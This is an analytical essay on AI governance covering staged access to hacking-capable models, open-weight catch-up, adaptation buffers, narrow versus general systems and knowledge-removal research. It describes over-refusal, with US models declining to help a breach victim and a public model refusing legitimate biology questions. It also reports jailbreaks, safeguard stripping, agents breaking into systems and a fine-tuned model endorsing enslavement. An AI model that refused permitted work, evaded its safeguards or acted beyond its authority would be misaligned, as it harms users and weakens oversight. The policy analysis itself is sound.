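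Medical law already covers diagnostic systems. Regulators in the EU and the United States review medical devices before sale, and the EU AI Act will add duties in 2028. Since January 2026, Texas has required health-care providers to tell patients about the use of AI in their treatment. These rules are meant to ensure that a system is accurate enough, whereas companies set their thresholds to identify models that are too capable. A system that diagnosed twice as well as any doctor would cross none of those thresholds, which is reasonable because the main danger from a diagnostic system is a wrong answer.

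Medical rules leave a gap because they depend on a system's intended purpose. A company needs approval to sell a diagnostic tool, but a general-purpose chatbot may give similar advice without approval if its developer doesn't market it for diagnosis.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents about AI and found that health care received relatively little attention, although experts consider it highly vulnerable to AI's risks. The study left out general laws, which can also apply to AI, so this finding doesn't show that health care is unregulated.

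For the hacking model, rules based on size and rules based on ability work well together. A model like GPT-6 Astra is large enough to fall under the California and EU rules, and OpenAI's framework covers its hacking ability. Rules based on size alone would treat it the same as an equally large model that couldn't hack. Criminal law forbids breaking into computers with any tool, but police have to find the attacker, who may be in another country.

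The biological model is the hardest for existing rules to cover. Suppose a university laboratory trains the 7-billion-parameter model described above and lets anyone download it. Designing viruses that kill bacteria is not on the EU's high-risk list, and the model is far below every computing threshold. The laboratory probably has no safety framework like OpenAI's. A RAND assessment might rate the model "Red", but that rating creates no legal duty. The EU's new liability rules also exempt free, open-source software that developers supply outside any commercial activity.

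Laws against biological weapons apply to anyone who builds one, whatever software they use, but they don't require the laboratory to test its biological model before release. OpenAI's Critical threshold might cover the risk indirectly if someone used a more general model to operate the biological one, because it includes models that can complete the whole process when connected to tools. It would not cover an expert's use of the biological model without a general model's help.

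## Who should have access to a dangerous ability, and when?

A dangerous hacking ability should go first to the people who can repair the most important systems, and then to others in stages. Flaws would stay unfixed if nobody could use it, but giving it to everyone at once would help attackers before most organisations had installed any repairs. The head start is short, because open-weight models match the hacking skill of the best closed ones about four to seven months later, and a flaw that attackers already exploit typically takes about three months to patch.

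### Five degrees of access

People can ask a model to find a program's flaws in order to fix the program or to attack it. In June 2026 the US government issued a directive to suspend access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in response to a reported *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

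Refusing such requests can hurt the victims of an attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the leading US models declined to help Hugging Face investigate, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Developers therefore also consider who is asking.

| Degree of access | Example | Main drawback |
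|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Mythos Preview before Anthropic shared it | Outsiders can't use it to repair their systems |
| A chosen group of defenders | Project Glasswing | The developer picks who gets protection first |
| Verified professionals | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Some honest people can't prove that they qualify |
| Public access with refusals and monitoring | Claude Fable 5 | Safeguards block some honest work and miss some attacks |
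| Open weights | GLM-5.2 | Nobody can withdraw the model |

A developer can offer several levels of access at once. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has safeguards that block or limit risky work, and vetted organisations get Mythos.

Open release is the only kind of access that cannot be undone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run copies that nobody can monitor. The safeguards were already weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got around this by asking again. Open weights also benefit security, because an organisation can use them without sending its data to anyone, and no company or government can switch them off.

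### Who got into Project Glasswing

Anthropic's 11 launch partners in April 2026 included Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose operating systems and browsers run on most of the world's computers and phones, so a single fix by one of them can protect very many people. The partners agreed to use Mythos Preview for defence and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and offered free credits. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

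Goldstein observes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that the group left out OpenAI. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, Fox found no known member from Europe or any other middle power. Access then widened, with one abrupt interruption.

| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | It adds about 150 more, based in over 15 countries |
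| About 9 June | It releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic turns both off for everyone |
| Later | Anthropic restores Mythos 5 for some US organisations, with government approval |
| August | It offers Mythos 5's hacking skills through security companies' products |
| 6 October | It opens a three-tier programme to security professionals |

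The June expansion brought in power, water, health-care and communications organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for a place.

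### How professionals prove that they qualify

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the October tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised practice attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
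| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

An individual needs a government photo ID and a paid account. For Red Team Access, a security firm must run background checks and provide evidence such as credit for a recently catalogued flaw. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Every tier forbids some acts, such as extortion and mass destruction of data.

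OpenAI admitted far more people from the start. A week after the Glasswing announcement, it said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company prefers objective identity checks that it can increasingly automate. But it initially limited its most permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted users.

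Under its published terms for the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI has more discretion than that principle suggests. It considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security community, and buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Anthropic began with a short list and OpenAI with a broad programme, but both now check identities, offer several tiers of access and decide for themselves who qualifies.

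Identity checks can't show what a person will do, and a thief may steal an honest member's account. If each of n organisations has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an attacker in this way, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

That comes to 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200. Anyone running a large programme should therefore expect misuse and be ready to catch it. Anthropic can limit and detect misuse because members never hold the weights. It requires organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working, and it keeps most members' data for a time to look for misuse.

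### Should a company decide alone?

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist David Lie accept that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly, but they object that a private company is choosing which infrastructure gets defended first, while the people who would suffer from a mistake have no say. They also complain that Anthropic published the model's successes but not its rate of false alarms, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the decision was sound.

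Anthropic's defenders can reply that somebody had to decide quickly and that no public body had a process ready. This is a good defence of a temporary decision but not of a permanent arrangement.

Anthropic's statements show why outside scrutiny would help. On 2 June it wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. About a week later it released Fable 5, and it soon described that model's safeguards as substantially more effective than any earlier ones. The release may have been reasonable, since government and private testers had helped probe the safeguards for thousands of hours, but the public had no agreed standard for checking what had changed.

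### Who is left exposed

Repairs to common software also protect people who never join a programme. When Microsoft fixes Windows, a small clinic in a poor country benefits as soon as it installs the update. But a regional bank that runs its own unusual software gets no such help.

Schneier and Lie expect Mythos Preview to work best on widely used programs, which resemble its training data, and worst on systems such as medical devices and industrial controllers. They think this gap could be dangerous because an attacker who knows those systems well could supply the missing expertise. They recommend giving access to academic researchers and specialists in such fields, since 50 companies can't replace the knowledge of a whole research community. Anthropic has moved in that direction, and now estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need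 the most advanced tools. In June there were about 200 members, roughly a thousandth of that number at most.

Volunteers can apply for Defense Access. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April. In August it added a $35 million fund for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). The fund consists of credits for using Claude, but many volunteers lack time more than computing power.

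A foreign organisation, such as a French hospital, could meet all of Anthropic's conditions and still lose access because of a decision in Washington. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the June directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. Fox advises middle powers to negotiate access with the United States or China and to find leverage to ensure those deals are kept.

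Open-weight models would free defenders from that dependence. Z.ai argues that a world with open "attack surfaces" also needs an "open shield", and it offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Given the evidence about patching, Papadatos is more convincing about newly discovered abilities, but Delangue's argument is stronger once attackers already have the ability.

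### How soon others catch up

Restricting one company's model helps only until similar models appear elsewhere. In several recent comparisons, open-weight models were well under a year behind closed models at hacking.

| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking benchmarks | 6–7 months |
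| AISI, Kimi K3.1 Pro on three newer simulated networks | 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |

Epoch AI's October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights in November, and the model matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had introduced in June.

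The measured delay depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* examines 17 benchmarks of various abilities and finds a delay of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so public scores may understate the delay.

Even so, withholding Mythos Preview delayed public access to its hacking ability for less time than some people expected. In April, Fox thought open-weight models would need one to two years to catch up. Since Mythos 5 was an improved version of Mythos Preview, the Kimi result suggests that anyone could download a model with comparable hacking ability after about seven months.

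### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the limited time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability, when people know what is coming and can prepare. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she argues that governments should use the buffer to make society more resilient, because they can't keep an ability scarce indefinitely.

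Her argument depends on the difference between the best model at any moment and a fixed level of ability. Training the best model costs more each year, so governments can watch the few companies that can afford it. But once one company reaches a certain level, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough soil to extract the uranium from. Controls on a fixed AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective.

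In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had made a similar case and added that restrictions on a model also block its beneficial uses. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though uranium was a physical bottleneck.

Toner still supports temporary limits, which lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability. Better forecasts also lengthen it, because preparations can start earlier. She wants governments to use that time to encourage new defensive tools, plan for recovery from a major attack, and help power companies and hospitals improve their security. She warns that this may fail if AI advances very fast or if one improvement suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

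### Does the buffer leave enough time for repairs?

Suppose a software maker gets access to a new model a days after its announcement and takes r days to find and fix a serious flaw. Its customers then take i days to install the patch. If a comparable open-weight model appears after B days, the time to spare is

M = B − (a + r + i)

The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit is 87 days (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). We assume that the maker needs 60 days to produce the patch. Glasswing expanded in June, 56 days after its April launch, so *a* is 0 for an original member and 56 for one admitted in June.

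| Assumed buffer | Maker admitted in April | Maker admitted in June |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (122 days) | 25 days too late | 81 days too late |
| 6 months (183 days) | 36 days to spare | 20 days too late |
| 7 months (213 days) | 66 days to spare | 10 days to spare |

With a six-month buffer, the repair reaches a typical customer in time if the member is admitted in April, but too late if it is admitted in June. Faster installation would help even more than a longer buffer. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic estimates most centrally managed Windows computers have to restart by day 11, which completes the update. Cutting the installation time, i, from 87 days to 11 would shorten the process by 76 days, while lengthening the buffer from four months to six adds only 61. Every case in the table would then finish in time except a member admitted in June with a four-month buffer, which would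 be five days late.

Real results will often be worse, because half of all patches take longer than the median. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws detected on their systems (Sultan, 2026, *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

Attackers may also strike before the buffer ends, since a patch can reveal the flaw it repairs. Pogorelec (2026) reports, using data from the security company Rapid7, that 71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

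A six-month buffer is therefore enough to repair the most important software if its makers get access early, but not all software. Experts quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) expect a period within the next two to three years when attackers are automating their work with AI but defenders are not yet seeing the benefits.

### Why biology needs stricter limits

Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which is longer than the buffer for hacking, and many countries waited much longer for doses. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Most of these measures take years, so the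 case for delaying wide access is stronger for biology than for hacking.

Withholding the ability also hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity, because every organisation has computers to secure but only a small number of laboratories need help with the most dangerous work on viruses. It is hard to block that work without also blocking ordinary medicine. Anthropic has made its public Fable models refuse professional questions about biology and drug development, which does serious harm if it delays a useful drug. The company has set up a separate programme that lets vetted life scientists use Mythos models.

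These limits do little if other developers don't adopt them. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US models CAISI compared it with. Users can easily remove an open-weight model's refusals, but they would have to add missing knowledge themselves, so developers of these models could leave dangerous material out of the training data, as Evo's developers did with certain viruses.

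### Who could decide instead?

A government has more right than a company to decide who gets protection first, but the June directive was a poor model for such a decision. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the dispute, says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it cut off American defenders too, because Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic says it would accept a law that let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

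Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from companies and governments might eventually take over work like Glasswing. Schneier and Lie want internationally coordinated audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for researchers.

These proposals could be combined. A public body could set the criteria for each tier and hear appeals, while companies check identities and watch for misuse. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can try again after seven days, but Anthropic still decides. Independent testers could measure how quickly other models are catching up, so that access could widen before attackers get the same ability. The public body would need members from several countries, or hospitals in other countries would still depend on the US government.

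It would also need some influence over open-weight developers, many of which are Chinese. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones. Unless that changes, any rule for closed models will control access to an ability only until an open model has the same ability.

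## Should societies build narrow systems instead of general ones?

Societies should choose a narrow system when one can do the job, because its users can find out how often it is wrong. But narrow systems are unlikely to replace general ones. General-purpose models are already on sale, cost less to adapt to a new task, and become more useful as people let them do more without supervision. A police force can decide to buy only narrow tools whatever other countries do, but a ban on the most powerful general systems would need at least the United States and China to take part.

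### Drexler's bounded services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the fullest version of the idea that many limited systems could together do everything people want from a general one. Drexler calls these systems AI services. Each performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, and then stops. One service could propose a plan, another could look for flaws in it, and a third could predict whether people would approve. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could grow until it could do anything a single AGI could.

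Drexler argues that improving a system for a bounded task can make it safer, because developers who care about cost will leave out whatever the task doesn't need. A car built for racing, for example, can't carry a load of passengers. Developers can also limit the information a system receives, restart it so it keeps nothing from earlier jobs, or copy only the skills the task needs into a smaller model.

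He proposes voluntary guidelines rather than bans. The guidelines would place little burden on developers and build on their existing habits, such as testing parts separately, so developers would enforce the guidelines themselves. He expects someone to build AGI anyway unless others actively prevent it, but hopes that by then people will have very capable services to help them control it.

### Aguirre's limits on general systems

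In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent superintelligence and to keep AGI from being built until someone can show that it is controllable. Aguirre is a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. He thinks the worst dangers come from combining three properties. *Autonomy* is the ability to carry out long or complex tasks with little supervision. *Generality* is a wide range of abilities, including the ability to learn new tasks. He defines *intelligence* as matching human experts at what the system does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

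| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
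| 4 | Above either computing cap | Banned | Banned |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AlphaFold would be in Tier 1 because it is expert at one task but neither general nor autonomous. The Tier 4 caps are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations per second for running a model. Countries could raise these caps only by international agreement.

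Courts would also hold the developer of a Tier 3 system liable for any harm it caused, even if the developer hadn't been careless, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. A company can't pay for a catastrophe larger than its assets, and criminal penalties partly address this problem because executives could still go to prison if the company went bankrupt. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive, small or provably safe.

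National authorities would enforce the caps at first, and an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants would join them later. Both would rely on the chips. A chip could be built to stop working unless it regularly received permission to continue, and to prove its approximate location by answering a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the sender.

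AI has advanced since Aguirre published the plan in March 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network unaided, arguably belongs in Tier 3 already. A government that adopted the plan today would have to review and possibly withdraw products that people already use, which is much harder than stopping a product before anyone builds it.

Like other computing thresholds, the caps would have to fall as training became more efficient. Aguirre accepts that they might not be useful for long, and that regulators might have to rely on tests of risk and ability instead.

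### Microsoft's field-limited superintelligence

Microsoft is the largest company to have adopted a version of this idea. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), who runs the company's AI division, announced a team to build systems that far surpass people within chosen fields. He wants these systems to have "real restrictions on autonomy" and expects them to be easier to control than a superintelligence without limits. His main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO has outscored doctors on difficult simulated cases. He also hopes for advances in batteries, new materials and fusion power.

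The plan rules out unlimited systems with a high degree of autonomy but doesn't define how much autonomy is too much. Suleyman welcomes outside oversight but doesn't name anyone who could stop the company, so Microsoft enforces its own limits. He also acknowledges that developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster, which creates a collective action problem.

It is doubtful how narrow the programme is. One of Suleyman's three examples is an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and organize their lives, which is a very general product. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the launch as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI, although Suleyman rejects the idea that there is such a race. Microsoft AI now offers its own reasoning and coding models. Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*,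 2026) that the team is building the company's own frontier models and tuning them for particular industries. Those would be general-purpose models with specialist training, whereas the safety argument depends mostly on systems being narrow, as AlphaFold is.

### Why a stated task makes a system easier to check

The strongest argument for narrow systems comes from police work, where a mistake can take away someone's liberty. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) compares older police tools, such as facial recognition, with general-purpose models that summarize evidence or draft reports.

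A face-matching system has one task, which is to estimate whether two pictures show the same person. Its developers need pictures with known answers to train it, and they can use others to count its mistakes. If it makes no mistakes in n randomly chosen tests, its true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

3 / n

so 3,000 tests without an error would put the rate below 0.1%, provided the test pictures resemble those the police will use. Testers can repeat the count for each ethnic group and see whether the system treats one worse than another. The output is also bounded. An officer receives a score and has to decide what to do with it, so it is clear which part of the decision was the machine's and which was the officer's.

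If an officer asks a language model to summarize a witness statement, many different summaries could be acceptable, and one that contains only true sentences could still mislead by leaving something out. Bias is also harder to count. Relins and Birks give the example of a model that describes one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed", which an error rate might never reveal. The model can produce fluent explanations of its choices, but studies they cite have found that such explanations often don't reflect how the model reached its answer.

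Human review is a weaker safeguard for a summary than for a face match. To find an omission, the officer has to read the whole statement, which is the work the model was supposed to save. An officer who doesn't read the statement is approving the summary largely because it is well written.

Relins and Birks add that narrow tools used to be few because they were hard to build. Each one needed labelled data and specialist engineers, so researchers had time to study those that police forces adopted. Someone can now put a general-purpose model to a new use by writing a prompt, and test results from one use may be a poor guide to how the model performs in the next. A force with 200 such uses might need 200 separate evaluations, and might have to repeat them whenever the supplier updated the model.

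They therefore recommend that public services prefer a narrow tool wherever one is practical and record their reasons when it isn't. They also recommend pausing operational police use of general-purpose models until researchers can evaluate particular uses, and setting up an independent body to oversee this.

Relins and Birks's argument is convincing for open-ended text but weaker for a general-purpose model that gives a restricted answer. They want the rules to depend on the underlying model, however specialized the product built on it appears. By that standard MAI-DxO is general-purpose, because it directs a language model. Yet its task is to name a diagnosis, and researchers can count how often the diagnosis is right. Much of the safety benefit of a narrow system therefore comes from restricting the task and the answer, and some of that benefit is available with any kind of model. A general-purpose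 model still carries extra risks, such as biases from its training text and changes the supplier makes without the user's knowledge.

A narrow tool can also fail despite good test results, as Epic's sepsis predictor and the Go program KataGo did. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow tools in criminal justice have a record of failures. But investigators have a better chance of finding such failures in a narrow system, because they know what it was supposed to do.

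### Cost

General-purpose models are now often the cheapest way to get a specialist skill. Suppose a narrow tool costs F to build and c₁ each time someone uses it, while a general-purpose model costs almost nothing to set up and c₂ per use. The narrow tool becomes cheaper after

n = F / (c₂ − c₁)

uses. If the tool costs $500,000 to build and a tenth of a cent per report, and the general model costs five cents per report, that point comes after about 10.2 million reports. A police force with 100,000 reports a year would wait 102 years. A national service that handled 10 million reports a year would pass it in just over a year, so governments could make narrow tools more practical by building them once and sharing them. Falling prices for general models would push that point further away.

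An agency may be unable to build a narrow tool for reasons other than money. Relins and Birks accept that such a tool often won't be viable because the training data doesn't exist or the task is too new.

Goldfeder and colleagues would reply that a specialized system should outperform a general one with equal resources, but buyers rarely have such a pair to choose from. Aguirre suggests a compromise in which developers use half of a fixed computing budget for general training and half for a narrow set of skills. This might produce superhuman ability in one field and near-human ability elsewhere. It is a plausible way to build a good product, but developers could no longer claim that the system can't do anything outside its field.

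Drexler argues that a system can have broad knowledge and still be limited to a narrow role. A translation system, for example, translates better if it knows about the world. Language models support this argument, since one model can translate, write code or answer medical questions depending on its instructions. But they weaken the case for his expectation that combining separate specialist components would be the natural way to build broad abilities.

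### Why tools tend to become agents

Even a tool that only gives advice may later be given the power to act. In a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act for themselves have two advantages over systems that only advise. The first is economic, because nobody has to wait for a person to read each suggestion and carry it out. The second is that they can become more capable by choosing which data to learn from, running experiments to settle questions, or spending more computing on the hardest part of a problem.

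A coding assistant illustrates the first advantage. If a job takes 300 actions and a programmer spends 20 seconds approving each one, approval alone takes 100 minutes. The programmer will be tempted to approve all the actions in advance, and a company whose programmers do so may finish sooner than a more cautious rival.

Events since 2016 have largely supported Branwen's argument. Developers now sell models that write and run programs, use websites and work for hours without supervision. Drexler expected competition to create little incentive to hand *strategic* decisions to AI, which is compatible with agents that choose their own steps towards a goal set by a person. But he also regards open-ended agents, such as one told simply to make money, as a particularly difficult problem, and many people would want an agent like that.

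Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models with little ability to plan ahead, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would lack some of what customers pay for, so he relies on law to change the incentives. An autonomous version might still be more profitable, but its developer would face strict liability and a demanding approval process. That could deter a company with offices and assets to lose, but it would do little to stop a user who downloads an open-weight model and connects it to tools at home.

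### When narrow services join together

Drexler recognizes that a group of services could develop unintended and harmful agent-like behaviour. He sees no clear line between safe services and an unsafe agent, and calls for research on the conditions that produce such an agent. This risk resembles the "patchwork AGI" that Tomašev and colleagues describe, in which agents with complementary skills reach general ability together.

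Testing services individually doesn't show how they behave in combination. A collection of 100 services needs 100 individual tests, but it contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Most of these combinations will never be used, so testers can concentrate on the ones that will, provided somebody knows which those are.

Drexler replies that combining services doesn't automatically create a single mind with a single goal. Developers can make services compete or check one another, and a service that always gives the same output for the same input can't bargain with the others. He considers collusion fragile and easy to disrupt. Aguirre also favours combined systems, as long as people can follow what passes between the components and no component comes close to AGI by itself.

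These are good design principles, but they assume that one organization controls the design. When services from different companies call one another over the internet, there may be no developer who sees the whole system, and each could truthfully tell a regulator that its own part was narrow. A regulator would need to apply Aguirre's tiers to the combined system and make somebody responsible for it, probably the company that connects the parts.

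### When the narrow system is the danger

A rule that treats narrowness as a sign of safety would be wrong for some biological models. Under Aguirre's basic scheme, a model that was expert in virology but had no other abilities and could not act on its own would be in Tier 1, which has no requirements before training. He says in a footnote that such a model should probably go in a higher tier.

The exception matters because his three properties mainly measure the risk that a system will act against people's wishes, while a narrow model can be dangerous because it does exactly what a malicious expert asks. Drexler likewise warns that AI services could help people do intentional harm. Governments would need a second test, based on what a system could contribute to an attack, that covers specialist systems of any size. Medicine is a difficult case for Microsoft's approach for the same reason,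 since a system that can find cures for diseases may also be able to find ways to make them worse.

### Can developers keep a model narrow?

The most reliable way to keep a system narrow is to train it only on its task. AlphaFold can't write an email because it wasn't trained on language. This approach doesn't work for tasks that need language or common sense, so researchers have tried to remove particular abilities from general-purpose models.

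Leaving material out of the training data works fairly well for keeping factual knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models were no worse at other subjects, and they resisted later training on the missing material for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Methods that remove knowledge after training failed more than ten times sooner. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the protection.

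Filtering may work better as models grow. In January 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford reported an experiment in which they filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered models were only about as good at medical text as ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing.

Specialist models have been less successful so far. Evo 2's training data excluded viruses that infect humans, but James Black and colleagues (2025) restored some of the missing ability by training the model further on sequences from 110 of these viruses. Anyone with the weights, the data and enough skill could try the same.

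Removing knowledge from a finished model takes less computation than retraining it, but often hides the knowledge instead of erasing it. A newer approach steers dangerous knowledge into a separate set of parameters during training, which developers can then delete. When Igor Shilov and colleagues (2025) tried this on a small model trained on Wikipedia, recovering the deleted biology knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard removal method. This is a useful improvement, but if recovery after standard removal takes few steps, seven times as many may still be feasible.

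All these experiments remove one field and keep the rest. A superintelligence limited to one field would require removing everything except that field, which is much harder because a medical system, for example, needs language, statistics and chemistry, and each of those is useful for many other things. Hacking is similarly hard to separate from programming. Mythos Preview's hacking skill apparently came from better coding and reasoning, so there may be no set of documents whose removal would take away that skill and leave the programming intact.

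Training a general model further on one task doesn't make it narrow, and can change its behavior far outside that task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time.

The remaining option is to leave the ability in place and restrict what the model can reach. A model with no internet connection can't attack a website, however skilled it is. Such restrictions can fail, as they did in the security tests of summer 2026. They are more dependable when separate software enforces them than when the model is told to obey them. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually guarantee some of them, such as a working off switch. But none of these restrictions lasts once the model's weights are public.

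### If only some countries take part

Aguirre separates systems that governments should manage from those they should prohibit. One country can manage the products people use within its borders, but a developer can escape a local ban on building a system by moving abroad.

| Part of the proposal | If only some countries adopt it |
|---|---|
| Preferring narrow tools in public services | Works fully, because the buyer sets the terms |
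| Approval before release | Works for products sold there, but not for downloaded models |
| Strict liability | Works against companies with business or assets there |
| Filtering dangerous training data | Protects only the models whose developers do it |
| Computing caps | Depend on the countries that make advanced chips |
| A ban on superintelligence | Fails if any capable country continues |

Caps on computing could reach further than most national laws because few companies make the equipment. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, produces most of those chips. Aguirre would start with the United States asking every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips not to exceed the training cap. A small group of countries could slow developers elsewhere this way, but the pressure would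 also give China and others a reason to build their own supply. He therefore thinks the United States and China must each decide independently that superintelligence isn't in their interest, and then agree on how to check that the other is complying.

If only one country stopped advancing general AI, it would lose some influence over what came next. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind at hacking, so if American companies stopped at today's level, their rivals might catch up within a year and then move ahead. This might take somewhat longer, because developers who are behind learn a good deal from the leaders, who would no longer be advancing.

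Some narrow tools are worth building whatever other countries do. Aguirre proposes a national programme that would use AI to rewrite existing software so that a computer can prove it is secure. A country with such software would be safer from hackers, including those who use a general-purpose model from a country that accepted no limits.
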